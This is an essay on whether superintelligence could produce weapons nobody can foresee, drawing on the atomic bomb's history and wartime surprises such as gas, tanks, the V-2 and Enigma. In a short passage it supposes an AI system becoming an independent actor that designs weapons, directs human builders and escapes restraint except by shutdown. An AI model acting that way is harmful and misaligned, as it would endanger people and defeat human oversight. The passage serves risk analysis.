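# Unforeseeable weapons and superintelligence: how likely they are and how much they should count in risk estimates

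## What it means for a weapon to be unforeseeable

A weapon is unforeseeable, in the strict sense, if informed people could not have described it in advance, even in outline. The usual example is the atomic bomb, which depends on nuclear fission, an effect no scientist had identified ten years before Hiroshima. The idea has become more important with artificial intelligence (AI), because many arguments about how AI could cause a catastrophe rely at some step on weapons that the people making the argument cannot describe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about what would follow if AI could do the work of human researchers, lists destructive technologies including bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology, and ends the list with "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated".

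Claims about unforeseeable weapons are hard to judge because there is no design to check, and any example someone can name has already been foreseen. But it would be a mistake to consider only weapons that someone can describe, since a physicist who did so in 1930 would have left out nuclear fission.

People who estimate the risk from AI already count the routes to catastrophe that somebody has described, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a cyberattack. If unforeseen weapons are a serious possibility, leaving them out makes the estimates too low, but if the term is mostly a way of saying that anything could happen, including them raises the estimates without good reason.

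The AI system in these arguments is usually a superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including research and strategy. This is a much higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines as outperforming at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet that definition and still be far from able to discover physics that skilled humans have missed.

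As of October 2026, superintelligence is still hypothetical, though AI systems have improved very fast. The best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, according to the same paper. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and by early 2025 they outscored people with doctoral-level training on them. Systems have improved well beyond that since, and developers now use them for parts of AI research. Even so, the community forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus for when the first general AI system will arrive has moved later. The date was mid-2030 in February 2025, and Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 in July 2026. The definition of such a system includes a robotics test.

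Technological surprise is a broader category than unforeseen weapons. It means a new capability, or a new use of a known one, for which the other side has not prepared. Defence specialists have no standard definition, as participants discovered at a symposium summarised in the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* (2009). In 2013 the Academies, which advise the American government on science, defined military surprise as an event or capability "for which preparations are not in place".

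A side can know about a weapon and still be unprepared for it. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) gives the example of chaff, the strips of metal that British aircraft dropped in the Second World War to confuse German radar. The Germans understood the principle and had tested something similar, but they shut down their programme for fear that the British would learn of it. The British used chaff against them anyway. Many technological surprises therefore involve nothing unforeseen, although any unforeseen weapon would come as a technological surprise.

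### Four kinds of surprise

The surprised side lacks different things in different cases, and sometimes it lacks the physics. The atomic bomb depended on nuclear fission, which nobody knew about until shortly before the Second World War, and even the cleverest reasoning about existing weapons would not have revealed it.

In other cases the physics is known, but nobody has thought of the device. American stealth aircraft come close to this. The National Academies list them as a major breakthrough but note that they drew on pioneering work by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. The theory therefore came from the country whose radars the aircraft defeated. It is hard to say whether Soviet planners failed to imagine such an aircraft or imagined one and did not expect it to work, which weakens the example.

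A third possibility is that the device exists and its owner hides it. At the end of the Cold War the United States learned that the Soviet Union was still producing biological agents, more than 21 years after Moscow had pledged to stop. American experts knew perfectly well what such weapons were. They lacked a fact about another country. (The stealth programme was highly classified as well, so a single weapon can surprise people in more than one way.)

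Finally, a known weapon can have effects that nobody expected. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. According to *66 years ago*, a short historical note from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, still the largest of any American nuclear test. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing trawler. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

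For decades, the standard explanation for why Bravo surprised its designers was that they had underestimated how much one ingredient in the fuel would contribute. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where both work, do not support it, and an independent check at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate that something else in the original calculations was deficient, and they concede that the real reason may never be fully understood. This is more unsettling than the old account, because the designers had better information about the device than anyone else alive, and their successors still cannot explain the error seventy years later.

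Still, Bravo was an unforeseen weapon only in a weak sense. The designers had described the device correctly but got the size of its effect wrong. Errors of this kind go in both directions. In *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, Tracy (2026) studied four Russian long-range weapons first used in the war in Ukraine and found that expectations had been too high for some and too low for the others. Because new weapons frequently fall short of expectations, anyone who cites Bravo as evidence that weapons can be more destructive than predicted should also count the ones that were less so.

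The US Defense Intelligence Agency supplied a different list of four types for the 2009 symposium. It includes breakthroughs and secret progress, but also creative new uses of ordinary things, such as the airliners of September 11, 2001, and progress that is merely faster than expected, such as North Korea's nuclear programme at the time. Speed could matter a great deal if AI compresses decades of research into a few years, because targets may have no defence against a weapon that arrives twenty years early. But early arrival alone does not make a weapon unforeseen, since people could describe it all along.

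### Foreseeable by whom, when, and in how much detail

Whether a weapon was foreseeable depends on whose expectations count. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) counts a new weapon as a strategic surprise when decision makers are not expecting it. This is a low bar, since a minister can be surprised by something that specialists have discussed for years. Under the strict definition, a weapon is unforeseeable only if people who knew the relevant science as well as anyone at the time could not have foreseen it. By that definition, the hidden Soviet programme was a surprise but was not unforeseeable.

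Whether a weapon is foreseeable also depends on the date. In Ukraine, soldiers have turned cheap commercial drones into weapons by attaching arms or explosives to them. The National Academies point out that the materials, controls and communications that make this possible came out of separate lines of research long before anyone needed the result. Describing such a weapon in 1950 would have taken a remarkable imagination. By 2015 the parts were on sale, yet Tracy cites small drones as a recent case in which analysts failed to anticipate an effective technology.

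Hindsight makes it harder to judge fairly whether a weapon was foreseeable. According to the National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), even disruptive technologies should typically give some early sign, but people mostly recognise the signs afterwards. Once the weapon is known, it is easy to pick out the one article that pointed to it and forget the hundred others that led to nothing.

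Surprise can come even after a weapon is in use. Participants in the 2009 symposium distinguished four moments: somebody develops the technology, an adversary decides on a hostile act, the adversary uses the technology, and the target finds out. They thought the gap between the last two was growing, particularly in cyberspace. The victim of a data theft, unlike the victim of a bombing, may not find out for years.

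The hardest part of the definition to settle is how detailed a description must be for a weapon to count as foreseen. Requiring a full design would make almost every weapon unforeseen, while accepting any vague description would make none unforeseen, because somebody has always said that biology or computing will produce terrible new weapons. "Even in outline" has to mean something in between, and a workable reading is that an outline includes the effect the weapon exploits and roughly what it does to its target. By that standard, the drone swarms and nanotechnology listed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* are foreseen weapons, whether or not anyone ever builds them. Only the last item on the list, the technologies nobody has anticipated, might be unforeseeable in the strict sense.

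Combinations of known things are hard to place on this scale. War on the Rocks' *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* notes that Germany's opponents in 1940 had the key technologies. France had more and better tanks than Germany, but the German army combined tanks, radios, aircraft and motorised infantry in a way its enemies could not cope with. A French officer might have described each part accurately without foreseeing what they would do together.

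*Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) offers a formal way to see what is different about combinations. It defines unknown unknowns as relevant future contingencies that "lack an ex ante description", meaning one given beforehand. Sinclair-Desgagné pictures existing knowledge as a table in which the rows are things, the columns are properties, and a cross in a box means that the thing has the property. His toy example has three rows and three columns, with five crosses and four empty boxes.

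A discovery can add rows and columns to this table or put a cross in a box that was empty. Sinclair-Desgagné proves that any new link between an old thing and an old property must lie in the "negative" of the original table, the table of its empty boxes. This is nearly obvious, but it is useful because anyone can draw up the negative table today and search it. In his example, the discovery adds two rows, one column and six crosses, and only one of the crosses falls in a box that was already there.

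The proportion in Sinclair-Desgagné's example means nothing, since he made the example up, but the distinction between empty boxes and new columns applies well to weapons. A weapon that uses a known effect in an unimagined device is often an empty box in a table of effects and devices, and a patient enough searcher could in principle find it by checking the boxes. A weapon that rests on an unknown effect needs a new column, and Sinclair-Desgagné says clearly that the method cannot predict which new things or properties will turn up. He also leaves open whether the method would be fruitful in practice. A realistic table would have an enormous number of empty boxes, nearly all empty for good reason, and a list of them would hardly count as foresight, though a machine could work through a list too long for people.

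### What has to happen before such a weapon does harm

An unforeseen weapon can cause a catastrophe only if it is physically possible, a person or AI system finds it, someone builds it, it defeats existing defences, and someone uses it.

Arguments about superintelligence tend to concentrate on finding new weapons, where extra intelligence most obviously helps. Extra intelligence cannot make a physically impossible weapon possible. Building a weapon takes materials, equipment and usually tests, and the Castle Bravo nuclear test showed that calculations made beforehand can be wrong. A weapon's effect also depends on countermeasures, which are any equipment, tactics or policies that reduce it. They need not be designed with the new weapon in mind, so a shelter or a quarantine may work against something its planners never thought of. Even a weapon's owner may not know how well it will work against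 defences. According to War on the Rocks, the United States has dozens of weapons that have never faced the full countermeasures of a great power. Whether a weapon is used depends on what its owner wants and fears, although a believable threat can sometimes achieve the same result as an attack.

A chain like this makes the danger look smaller than it is if ideas for weapons fail for unrelated reasons. Each weapon has to pass all five tests, but a superintelligence could try a great many ideas, and only one has to pass. If the ideas mostly fail for the same reason, such as physics leaving little room for new effects or every weapon needing a factory that nobody can hide, then trying more of them helps much less. Much of the disagreement about unforeseen weapons is about whether the ideas would mostly fail for the same reason.

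The chain also depends on who would use the weapon. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on behalf of the research organisation RAND, Mitre (2025) describes three possibilities. A state might use AGI to gain a sudden "wonder weapon", though his example, a crushing first cyberattack, is one he could describe in advance. Non-experts might get step-by-step help from an AI system acting as a "malicious mentor". Or the system might become an independent actor.

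A state can build a weapon more easily than a small group can because it has laboratories, factories and armed forces, but others can deter it by threatening its cities and government. A small group has far fewer resources and is harder to deter because it has much less to lose. Participants in the 2009 symposium thought that individuals and insurgents tend to use existing technologies in new ways, while states pursue longer plans that draw on technical advances. The malicious mentor would help small groups catch up with states on weapons that somebody already knows how to make. To help them build an unforeseen weapon, the AI system would have to invent it as well as teach them how to make it.

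An AI system acting on its own would have the opposite problem, because it would be good at making discoveries but unable to build anything physically. It might instead design the weapon and manage the people who build it, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes for the first advanced robots. Threats that restrain governments might have little effect on such a system, unless it depended on power stations and data centres that people could switch off. The three users could also overlap, for instance if a government built a weapon on the advice of an AI system whose aims differed from the government's.

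## How the atomic bomb went from unknown effect to weapon

H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel 25 years before scientists announced the discovery of nuclear fission. Whether the real bomb was unforeseeable depends on what physicists knew at each date and how much of the rest a smarter person could have worked out.

### Atomic energy before fission

Physicists in the early twentieth century knew that radioactive elements such as radium give off far more energy, weight for weight, than any fuel, but the energy comes out very slowly and nobody could speed it up. In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) imagined a scientist called Holsten who discovers in 1933 how to induce radioactivity in heavy elements. Wells wrote the novel in 1913 and dedicated it to a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, to which he said it owed long passages. In the story, Holsten's discovery has little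 practical use for another twenty years. Atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956, according to a summary quoted on The Technium, a technology blog.

Wells's bombs work by speeding up radioactive decay, and they keep erupting for weeks after they land. He knew where the energy would come from and had a fair idea of what it would do to a city, but he got the physics wrong, which was almost unavoidable in 1913.

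Better evidence about the energy came from Francis Aston, a Cambridge physicist who in 1919 made the first accurate measurements of the masses of individual atoms (Squires, *Francis Aston and the mass spectrograph*). Aston was mainly looking for isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses, but he also found that four hydrogen nuclei weigh slightly more than one helium nucleus (physics.info, *Binding Energy*). If hydrogen turns into helium, some mass disappears, and by Einstein's equation E = mc² it must come out as energy. The astronomer Arthur Eddington saw at once that this could explain why the Sun shines.

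Aston (1922), in *Isotopes*, calculated how much energy turning hydrogen into helium would release. Converting the gram or so of hydrogen in nine cubic centimetres of water (about two teaspoons) would destroy 0.0077 grams of mass and release around 200,000 kilowatt-hours. That is the energy of about 165 tonnes of TNT. Aston thought that anyone who learned to release it would have "powers beyond the dreams of scientific fiction". He also warned that the reaction might run out of control, consume all the hydrogen on Earth and turn the planet into a new star.

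By 1922 the amount of energy stored in atoms was in print. But Aston was writing about joining light atoms, and the bombs of 1945 split heavy ones. His warning about the new star was also wrong. A reader at the time had no good way to tell which parts of the passage to believe.

Some non-scientists also took the prospect seriously. In a 1924 essay, Winston Churchill asked whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day destroy a town. The website Ornaverum quotes the essay, and Churchill's biographer Graham Farmelo traces the image to Wells there.

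Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, doubted that anyone could control the atom well enough to make it do useful work, according to *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report from September 1923. Ten years later, on 11 September 1933, he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". People have quoted the remark ever since as an example of a major mistake by a great scientist.

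Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, defends Rutherford. He was discussing experiments in which an accelerator fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons miss. A hit can release more energy than the proton carried, but the accelerator wastes far more on the misses. This was a hopeless way to generate power, and it still is.

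This defence is incomplete, because Rutherford's conclusion was broader than his argument. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. It has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it and the objection to protons does not apply. *Nature*'s report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), describes the neutron as "a very powerful weapon of research" and a few sentences later dismisses all hope of power from atoms as "the merest moonshine".

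The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford deliberately played down the prospects of atomic energy because he dreaded the weapon it might lead to. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared its release before nations had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's idea is hard to test, because Rutherford would have said much the same in public whether he had honest doubts or was hiding his fears. His scepticism in 1923, before anyone had neutrons to work with, fits honest doubt a little better. Aston had become more confident, and by 1936 he was telling people that man would one day release and control the energy of the atom, according to the press article *Nobel medal sale highlights work of forgotten chemist*.

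### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, had read Wells's novel in 1932, and the following year he read a summary of Rutherford's speech. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he realized that if a neutron could make an atom give off two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom. In a large enough mass, the reaction would keep itself going. He applied for a British patent in June 1934 and had the Patent Office keep it secret, which it did until 1949.

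The historian Alex Wellerstein went through Szilard's chain reaction patent on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog and found that Szilard did not know which element would work. In the patent's main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth. This requires a particle made of two neutrons, which nobody had observed. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the chain never grows. Szilard also suggested a reaction that would multiply neutrons, but it consumes energy instead of releasing it. He mentioned uranium only as something that might emit X-rays.

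He had come closer in a claim dated March 1934, which he later removed. In it, he named uranium and thorium as examples of elements that might sustain a chain of ordinary neutrons, but he does not seem to have expected the atoms to split.

Wellerstein concludes that in 1934 it would have been completely reasonable to dismiss the patent. One of his readers objected that particles made of several neutrons were respectable speculation, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. That may show that Szilard was not a crank, but it would not have helped a military planner, who would have had to pick this patent out from all the other speculative ones and would then have found that the machine it described could not work. The idea did give Szilard a head start, because he already knew what to do with fission when it was discovered.

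### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom is a little over half as heavy as a uranium atom, and nobody expected a neutron to do more than knock a small piece off a nucleus. Within weeks, their former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. By the spring of 1939 experimenters in Paris and New York, including Szilard, had shown that each split also frees more than one neutron on average, which Szilard had needed for his chain reaction.

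From then on, nuclear physicists everywhere could conceive of a bomb, though many thought building one was not feasible. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, attributed the effect mainly to a rare isotope of uranium and doubted that any country could separate enough of it.

In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working at the University of Birmingham, changed British minds with a short memorandum. They argued that a bomb made from the rare isotope would need only a small fraction of the tons of uranium that people had assumed, little enough for an aircraft to carry. They also predicted that the radiation would go on killing people after the blast and that no shelter could protect a population. They thought the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with another. Most of the memorandum was right, more than five years before the first nuclear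 explosion. But their estimate of the uranium needed was far too low, because it depended on a quantity that nobody had measured and they had to guess.

The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build the bomb. It tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. On 6 August it dropped a uranium bomb, a type it had never tested, on Hiroshima, and three days later it dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Less than seven years had passed since Hahn and Strassmann's experiment.

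Most of the project was industrial. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a case study by the research group AI Impacts, cites two estimates of the project's cost in 2014 dollars. Wikipedia's estimate is about $26 billion, with 90 percent spent on factories and on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that sustain the chain reaction. The Brookings Institution's estimate is $20 billion.

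If the 90 percent figure is roughly right, physics, design and testing together took about a tenth of the money, so better thinking about the bomb itself could have saved only a small part of the cost. Saving much more would have required an easier way of making the material, and many of the world's best physicists and engineers were looking for one on the Manhattan Project.

### How large the jump was

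A chemical explosion rearranges the outer electrons of atoms, while fission splits the nucleus, where the forces are far stronger. One molecule of TNT releases about 10 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles) when it explodes, compared with about 200 million when one uranium nucleus splits. Because a TNT molecule and a uranium atom weigh almost the same, fission also releases roughly 20 million times as much energy per kilogram. A kilogram of uranium in which every atom split would release as much energy as about 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

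Real bombs fell well short of this ratio, mainly because most of a bomb's weight isn't fissile material, but they were still a large advance over earlier explosives. Grace (2015) writes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that no explosive known in 1940 had even double the power of TNT, weight for weight. Five years later the record stood at 4,500 times the power of TNT, and by 1960 it had reached 5 million times.

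AI Impacts estimated how far the atomic bomb departed from earlier progress in explosives. It collected figures for explosives from gunpowder onwards, using an online timeline and a comparison on Wikipedia, and recorded the weight of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of each. Assuming that power per kilogram had grown by a constant percentage each year before the bomb, it calculated that progress at the old rate would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the plutonium bomb of 1945.

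In a companion post, Grace (2015) estimated that explosives had doubled in power less than twice in 1,100 years, and then more than eleven times in one step. By this rougher calculation, eleven doublings at the earlier rate of 550 years or more each would have taken at least 6,000 years.

The exact number is not very reliable, because the old trend rests on a handful of explosives spread over eleven centuries, all within a factor of about three of one another. But the jump is large under any sensible choice of method. AI Impacts also tried a straight-line trend, and an exponential one that left out early gunpowder, and still got more than 3,000 years. It counted the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive filling of the others, which makes the jump look slightly smaller than it was.

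The jump in explosive power came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, with no natural source of energy in between. The chain reaction doesn't explain the jump because, as Grace points out, ordinary explosives work by chain reactions too. Improving chemical explosives would never have produced that jump, and studying those improvements could not have taught anyone about nuclei. A forecaster in 1930 who extended the trend in chemical explosives would have missed the bomb completely, but could at least have learned by reading Aston that the energy was there.

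However, the jump disappears if one measures explosive energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimated that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 per ton if the cost of the whole project is spread over the nine bombs built by then. TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy.

The first atomic bombs do not seem to have been cheap for their explosive power, but the evidence for this is thin, as AI Impacts admits. The cost of a single bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot about to bomb Nagasaki tells an admiral that his bomb cost about $25 million. The prices for chemical explosives cover only the explosive itself, which makes them look cheaper by comparison. Nuclear weapons also became much cheaper later, with a very rough figure of $400 per ton for an American plan of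 2013.

The advantage of atomic bombs was in delivery. A B-29 could carry at most about ten tons of ordinary bombs, so matching a 20-kiloton explosion would have taken about 2,000 B-29s, while a single one could carry the atomic bomb. Relying on one measure to estimate how dangerous a new weapon might be can therefore mislead. The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per pound, but it was no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

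### What a better reasoner could have known in 1930

Suppose that in 1930 someone far more capable than any living physicist had read everything in print but could not do experiments. That person could have got surprisingly far.

Aston's more precise masses, published in 1927, showed that atoms of middling weight are the most tightly bound. Joining light nuclei therefore releases energy, as Eddington had said of the Sun, and so does splitting a heavy nucleus into two middling ones. The reader could have calculated the energy from splitting, probably to within a factor of two, eight years before Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission.

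Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that a neutral particle, the neutron, might exist. In 1930 two German physicists, Walther Bothe and Herbert Becker, reported penetrating rays from beryllium that they took for gamma rays. A good enough reasoner might also have suspected that the rays included neutrons, which they did, and seen that a particle without a charge could get into a nucleus easily. Chemists already knew about chain reactions. Combining these ideas gives a chain reaction in heavy elements, driven by neutral particles and releasing millions of times the energy of the same mass of TNT, which is an outline of the atomic bomb.

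But the reader's list would have had many other entries, including Wells's accelerated decay, Aston's runaway hydrogen, and something like Szilard's carbon and beryllium. Most physicists in 1930 still thought that nuclei were made of protons and electrons, and nobody had a theory of the forces that held them together. Physicists could tell from masses which reactions would release energy, but not which ones would happen.

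A reader in 1930 could not have distinguished the atomic bomb from ideas for weapons that would fail. That required knowing whether a neutron splits a uranium nucleus or is simply absorbed by it, and how many neutrons are released if it splits. Nobody had measured either of these or could have calculated them. If uranium had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, the bomb would have been impossible, yet Aston's measurements of atomic masses and everything else in print in 1930 would have been practically the same. The amount of uranium-235 needed was also unknown, and Frisch and Peierls got it badly wrong even in 1940.

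The bomb required experiments, but the decisive ones were small. The apparatus Hahn and Strassmann used to discover fission fits on a table. A superior reasoner who could request experiments would have known which to request, and this might have saved more time than any amount of calculation.

Such a reasoner would also have interpreted the experimental results better. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced fission, but thought they had made new elements heavier than uranium. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested in the same year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. With Fermi's results and a few chemical tests, a better reasoner could plausibly have discovered fission four years early. Szilard already had the idea of a chain reaction, so governments might have started work on the bomb before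 the Second World War began, though they would still have had to build the factories.

The atomic bomb is a weaker example of an unforeseeable weapon than people usually suppose. A weapon that drew on the energy of atoms was foreseeable by 1914, since a novelist had described one. The fission bomb was unforeseeable in the strict sense to the physicists of 1930, none of whom described it. An ideal reader of the same journals would have seen it as one possibility among many, but could not have known from reading alone that it was the one that would work.

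After January 1939, any nuclear physicist could have described the bomb in outline. It still surprised people mostly because the work was secret. Even Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

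## How often a surprise weapon has decided a conflict

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a secret weapon that ended a war, though historians still argue about whether the bomb or the Soviet declaration of war did more to make Japan surrender. Few other weapons are as plausible an example. Most surprise weapons have worked only until the other side found a way to counter them.

A weapon can do impressive things without changing who wins. *Is military technology deterministic?* (Roland, 2020) discusses effectiveness, invincibility and decisiveness, three concepts that the historian Kelly DeVries brought to the debate. A rocket that nobody can shoot down is invincible in a sense, but it may do too little damage to affect the outcome. A reasonable test of decisiveness is whether the owner would probably have lost without the weapon, or would have needed much longer to win. The answer is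 always partly a guess, because we can't observe how the war would have gone without it.

### The usual course between near-equals

When two sides have similar science and industry, a new weapon usually goes through the same stages. One side develops it in secret and then uses it, often in small numbers and with partial success. The other side works out what happened, improvises some protection, develops better protection and eventually copies the weapon. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (2018) describes a cycle in which each side's solution becomes the other side's problem. The first side may also have its next weapon ready by the time the other side has countered the last one.

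Michael Handel, whom Military Strategy Magazine calls an early leader in intelligence studies, thought that technological surprise had seldom won a war by itself. In *Technological Surprise in War* (1987), he defined it as a temporary, one-sided advantage over an enemy who does not know about the weapon or has no countermeasure ready. The advantage is temporary because the enemy will usually develop a countermeasure.

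The time limit also forces the owner of a new weapon to choose between using a few early and waiting until there are enough for a large attack. Early use is a good test but reveals the secret. Waiting risks a leak, and the weapon may fail when the attack comes. Planners often make the choice harder by assuming that the enemy will not adapt. *On Flexibility*, a book on how armies recover from surprise, quotes the Israeli scholar Yehezkel Dror, who called this assumption a common failure in military planning.

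How long the advantage lasts depends heavily on the victim. British bombers first dropped chaff against German radar over Hamburg in July 1943. German night fighters changed their tactics within weeks and had better radar within months. In March 1944, night fighters and anti-aircraft guns shot down 95 of the nearly 800 bombers sent to Nuremberg.

Other armies have been much slower. *Desired organizational characteristics* (2021), a blog post that draws on Handel's cases and others, says that Soviet forces took about 18 months to adapt after Afghan guerrillas began firing Stinger anti-aircraft missiles at their helicopters in 1986. In North Africa in 1941, the Germans turned their 88 mm anti-aircraft gun on British tanks, and the British took several months to find out what was hitting them. The British had excellent anti-aircraft guns of their own, but regimental custom kept them from using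 those guns against tanks.

### Poison gas at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. The soldiers there, many of them Algerian, had no protection. Those who could run fled, leaving a gap about four miles wide in the Allied front.

The German infantry advanced about two miles and stopped. Their commanders had planned the attack as a trial, and the high command was moving troops to the Eastern Front, so there were hardly any reserves to send through the gap. The soldiers were also reluctant to walk into the gas, and it was getting dark. Canadian and British units closed the gap overnight. When the battle ended a month later, the Germans had gained some ground but had not taken Ypres.

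Fritz Haber, the chemist who had organised the attack, later complained that the army had wasted its chance by treating it as an experiment. A bigger attack might have achieved more, but it would have taken longer to prepare and been more likely to be discovered. The Allies had already had warnings. About a week before the attack, a German deserter carrying a protective pad told the French about the cylinders, but nobody took him seriously enough.

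Gas warfare was not a new idea either. At the Hague conference of 1899, several governments, including Germany's, had agreed not to use projectiles whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. German officials later argued that the agreement did not cover gas released from cylinders, because a cylinder was not a projectile. The Allies could describe the weapon but did not expect anyone to use it at that place and time.

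The Allies soon found ways to protect themselves. Two days after the first attack, the Germans released gas against the Canadians, some of whom held wet cloths over their faces and kept fighting. Within a few weeks, most Allied soldiers in the area had crude cotton pads, and by early July the British army in France had hoods with eyepieces. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos in September, and some of it drifted back over British troops. Both sides kept developing new gases and better masks until the end of the war.

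Gas killed perhaps 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about one percent of the military dead. Before its first use, people imagined a treacherous weapon with no possible defence, but by the end of the war the combatants considered it roughly comparable to high explosive. Tracy uses gas to illustrate the argument that most new weapons, including those that do better than expected, come to seem normal in this way, but accepts that nuclear weapons are an exception.

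Ypres is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. For several hours the Allies had no defense against gas, and they were lucky that the Germans had not prepared to exploit the attack. A better-prepared attacker might have won a major battle, although the Allies would still have had the rest of the front and most of the world's shipping.

### Tanks, rockets and nerve agents

Britain first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916. Only about two-thirds of its 49 tanks reached their starting positions, and the attack as a whole gained a little over a mile. The Germans answered with armour-piercing bullets, field guns in the front line and, by 1918, a large anti-tank rifle. They made only a half-hearted effort to copy the tank, building about 20.

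Tanks did better in larger numbers. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 400 of them broke through German defences in a day, but a counterattack ten days later took most of the ground back. At Amiens on 8 August 1918, the British had just over 400 tanks in action. Four days later only six were still in action, mainly because of breakdowns, damage and exhausted crews. Tanks helped win the war, along with artillery, the blockade and American troops, but by then they had been in use for two years and were no longer a surprise weapon.

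Aircraft developed in a similar way. In *War and Technology*, the historian Jeremy Black writes that aircraft in 1915 directed artillery fire and spotted Turkish columns crossing the Sinai towards the Suez Canal, but were not yet decisive even in a single battle.

The V-2, a German rocket that flew faster than sound, had no countermeasure. It first struck London in September 1944, and nobody ever shot one down. British intelligence had known for more than a year that a rocket was coming, but this did not help much. The British did use double agents to send false reports of where the rockets were landing, so that the Germans would aim short. The attacks ended in March 1945, when Allied armies overran the launch areas.

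Germany fired about 3,000 V-2s, each carrying roughly a ton of explosive, and they killed about 2,700 people in Britain and many more in Belgium. In one day in March 1945, British bombers dropped more than 4,500 tons of bombs on Dortmund. The V-2 was a remarkable invention but an expensive way to deliver explosive to a target the size of a city. More people probably died as forced labourers producing it than in the attacks.

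German nerve agents come closer than any of these to an unforeseen weapon in the strict sense. Chemists looking for insecticides discovered the first one in 1936, and Germany produced about 12,000 tonnes of it during the war. British chemists were studying related but much weaker compounds. The Allies did not learn what Germany had until they captured shells in April 1945.

Germany never used the nerve agents. In 1943 Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had them too, partly because American journals had stopped publishing on related subjects. They were wrong, but the Allies had large stocks of older gases and could have dropped them on German cities, which by then had little protection from bombers. Historians disagree about how much each of these threats mattered. Complete secrecy would have guaranteed surprise, but it also left Germany unable to know that it was ahead.

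The agents were never used, so nobody knows what effect they would have had. Allied gas masks would have given some protection, but the agents also act through the skin. It would therefore be a mistake to count this case as a failed surprise weapon. It shows that a government can keep a large stock of a weapon for years without using it or its enemies hearing of it, and a list of weapons used in war leaves out such cases.

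### Advantages that stay hidden

Firing a weapon reveals it to the enemy, but codebreaking can stay secret while it is in use. Polish mathematicians first broke the German Enigma cipher machine in 1932 and passed their methods to Britain and France in 1939. From 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a growing share of German military messages, and the Germans kept trusting the machine until the end of the war. The public learned about the codebreaking only in 1974.

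To keep the secret, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the enemy to see before attacking a convoy they had found through decoded messages, and sometimes they did not act on what they knew. They could also lose the advantage by accident. In February 1942, the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, which shut the codebreakers out for about ten months, although the navy did not know they had been reading its messages. Germany was reading some of the Allied convoy ciphers at the time.

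Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought that codebreaking had shortened the war by at least two years. Other historians think this estimate is too high, since the Allies had far more factories and men and, from August 1945, the atomic bomb. Codebreaking still seems more likely than the V-2 to have changed the course of the war, partly because the Germans never knew they needed a countermeasure.

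Public-key cryptography stayed secret for nearly as long. It lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, because the key that locks a message can be public while the key that opens it stays private. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea in 1969. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical ways to do it, Cocks in 1973 and Williamson, with a related method, soon afterwards. GCHQ made little use of these methods and disclosed them only in 1997.

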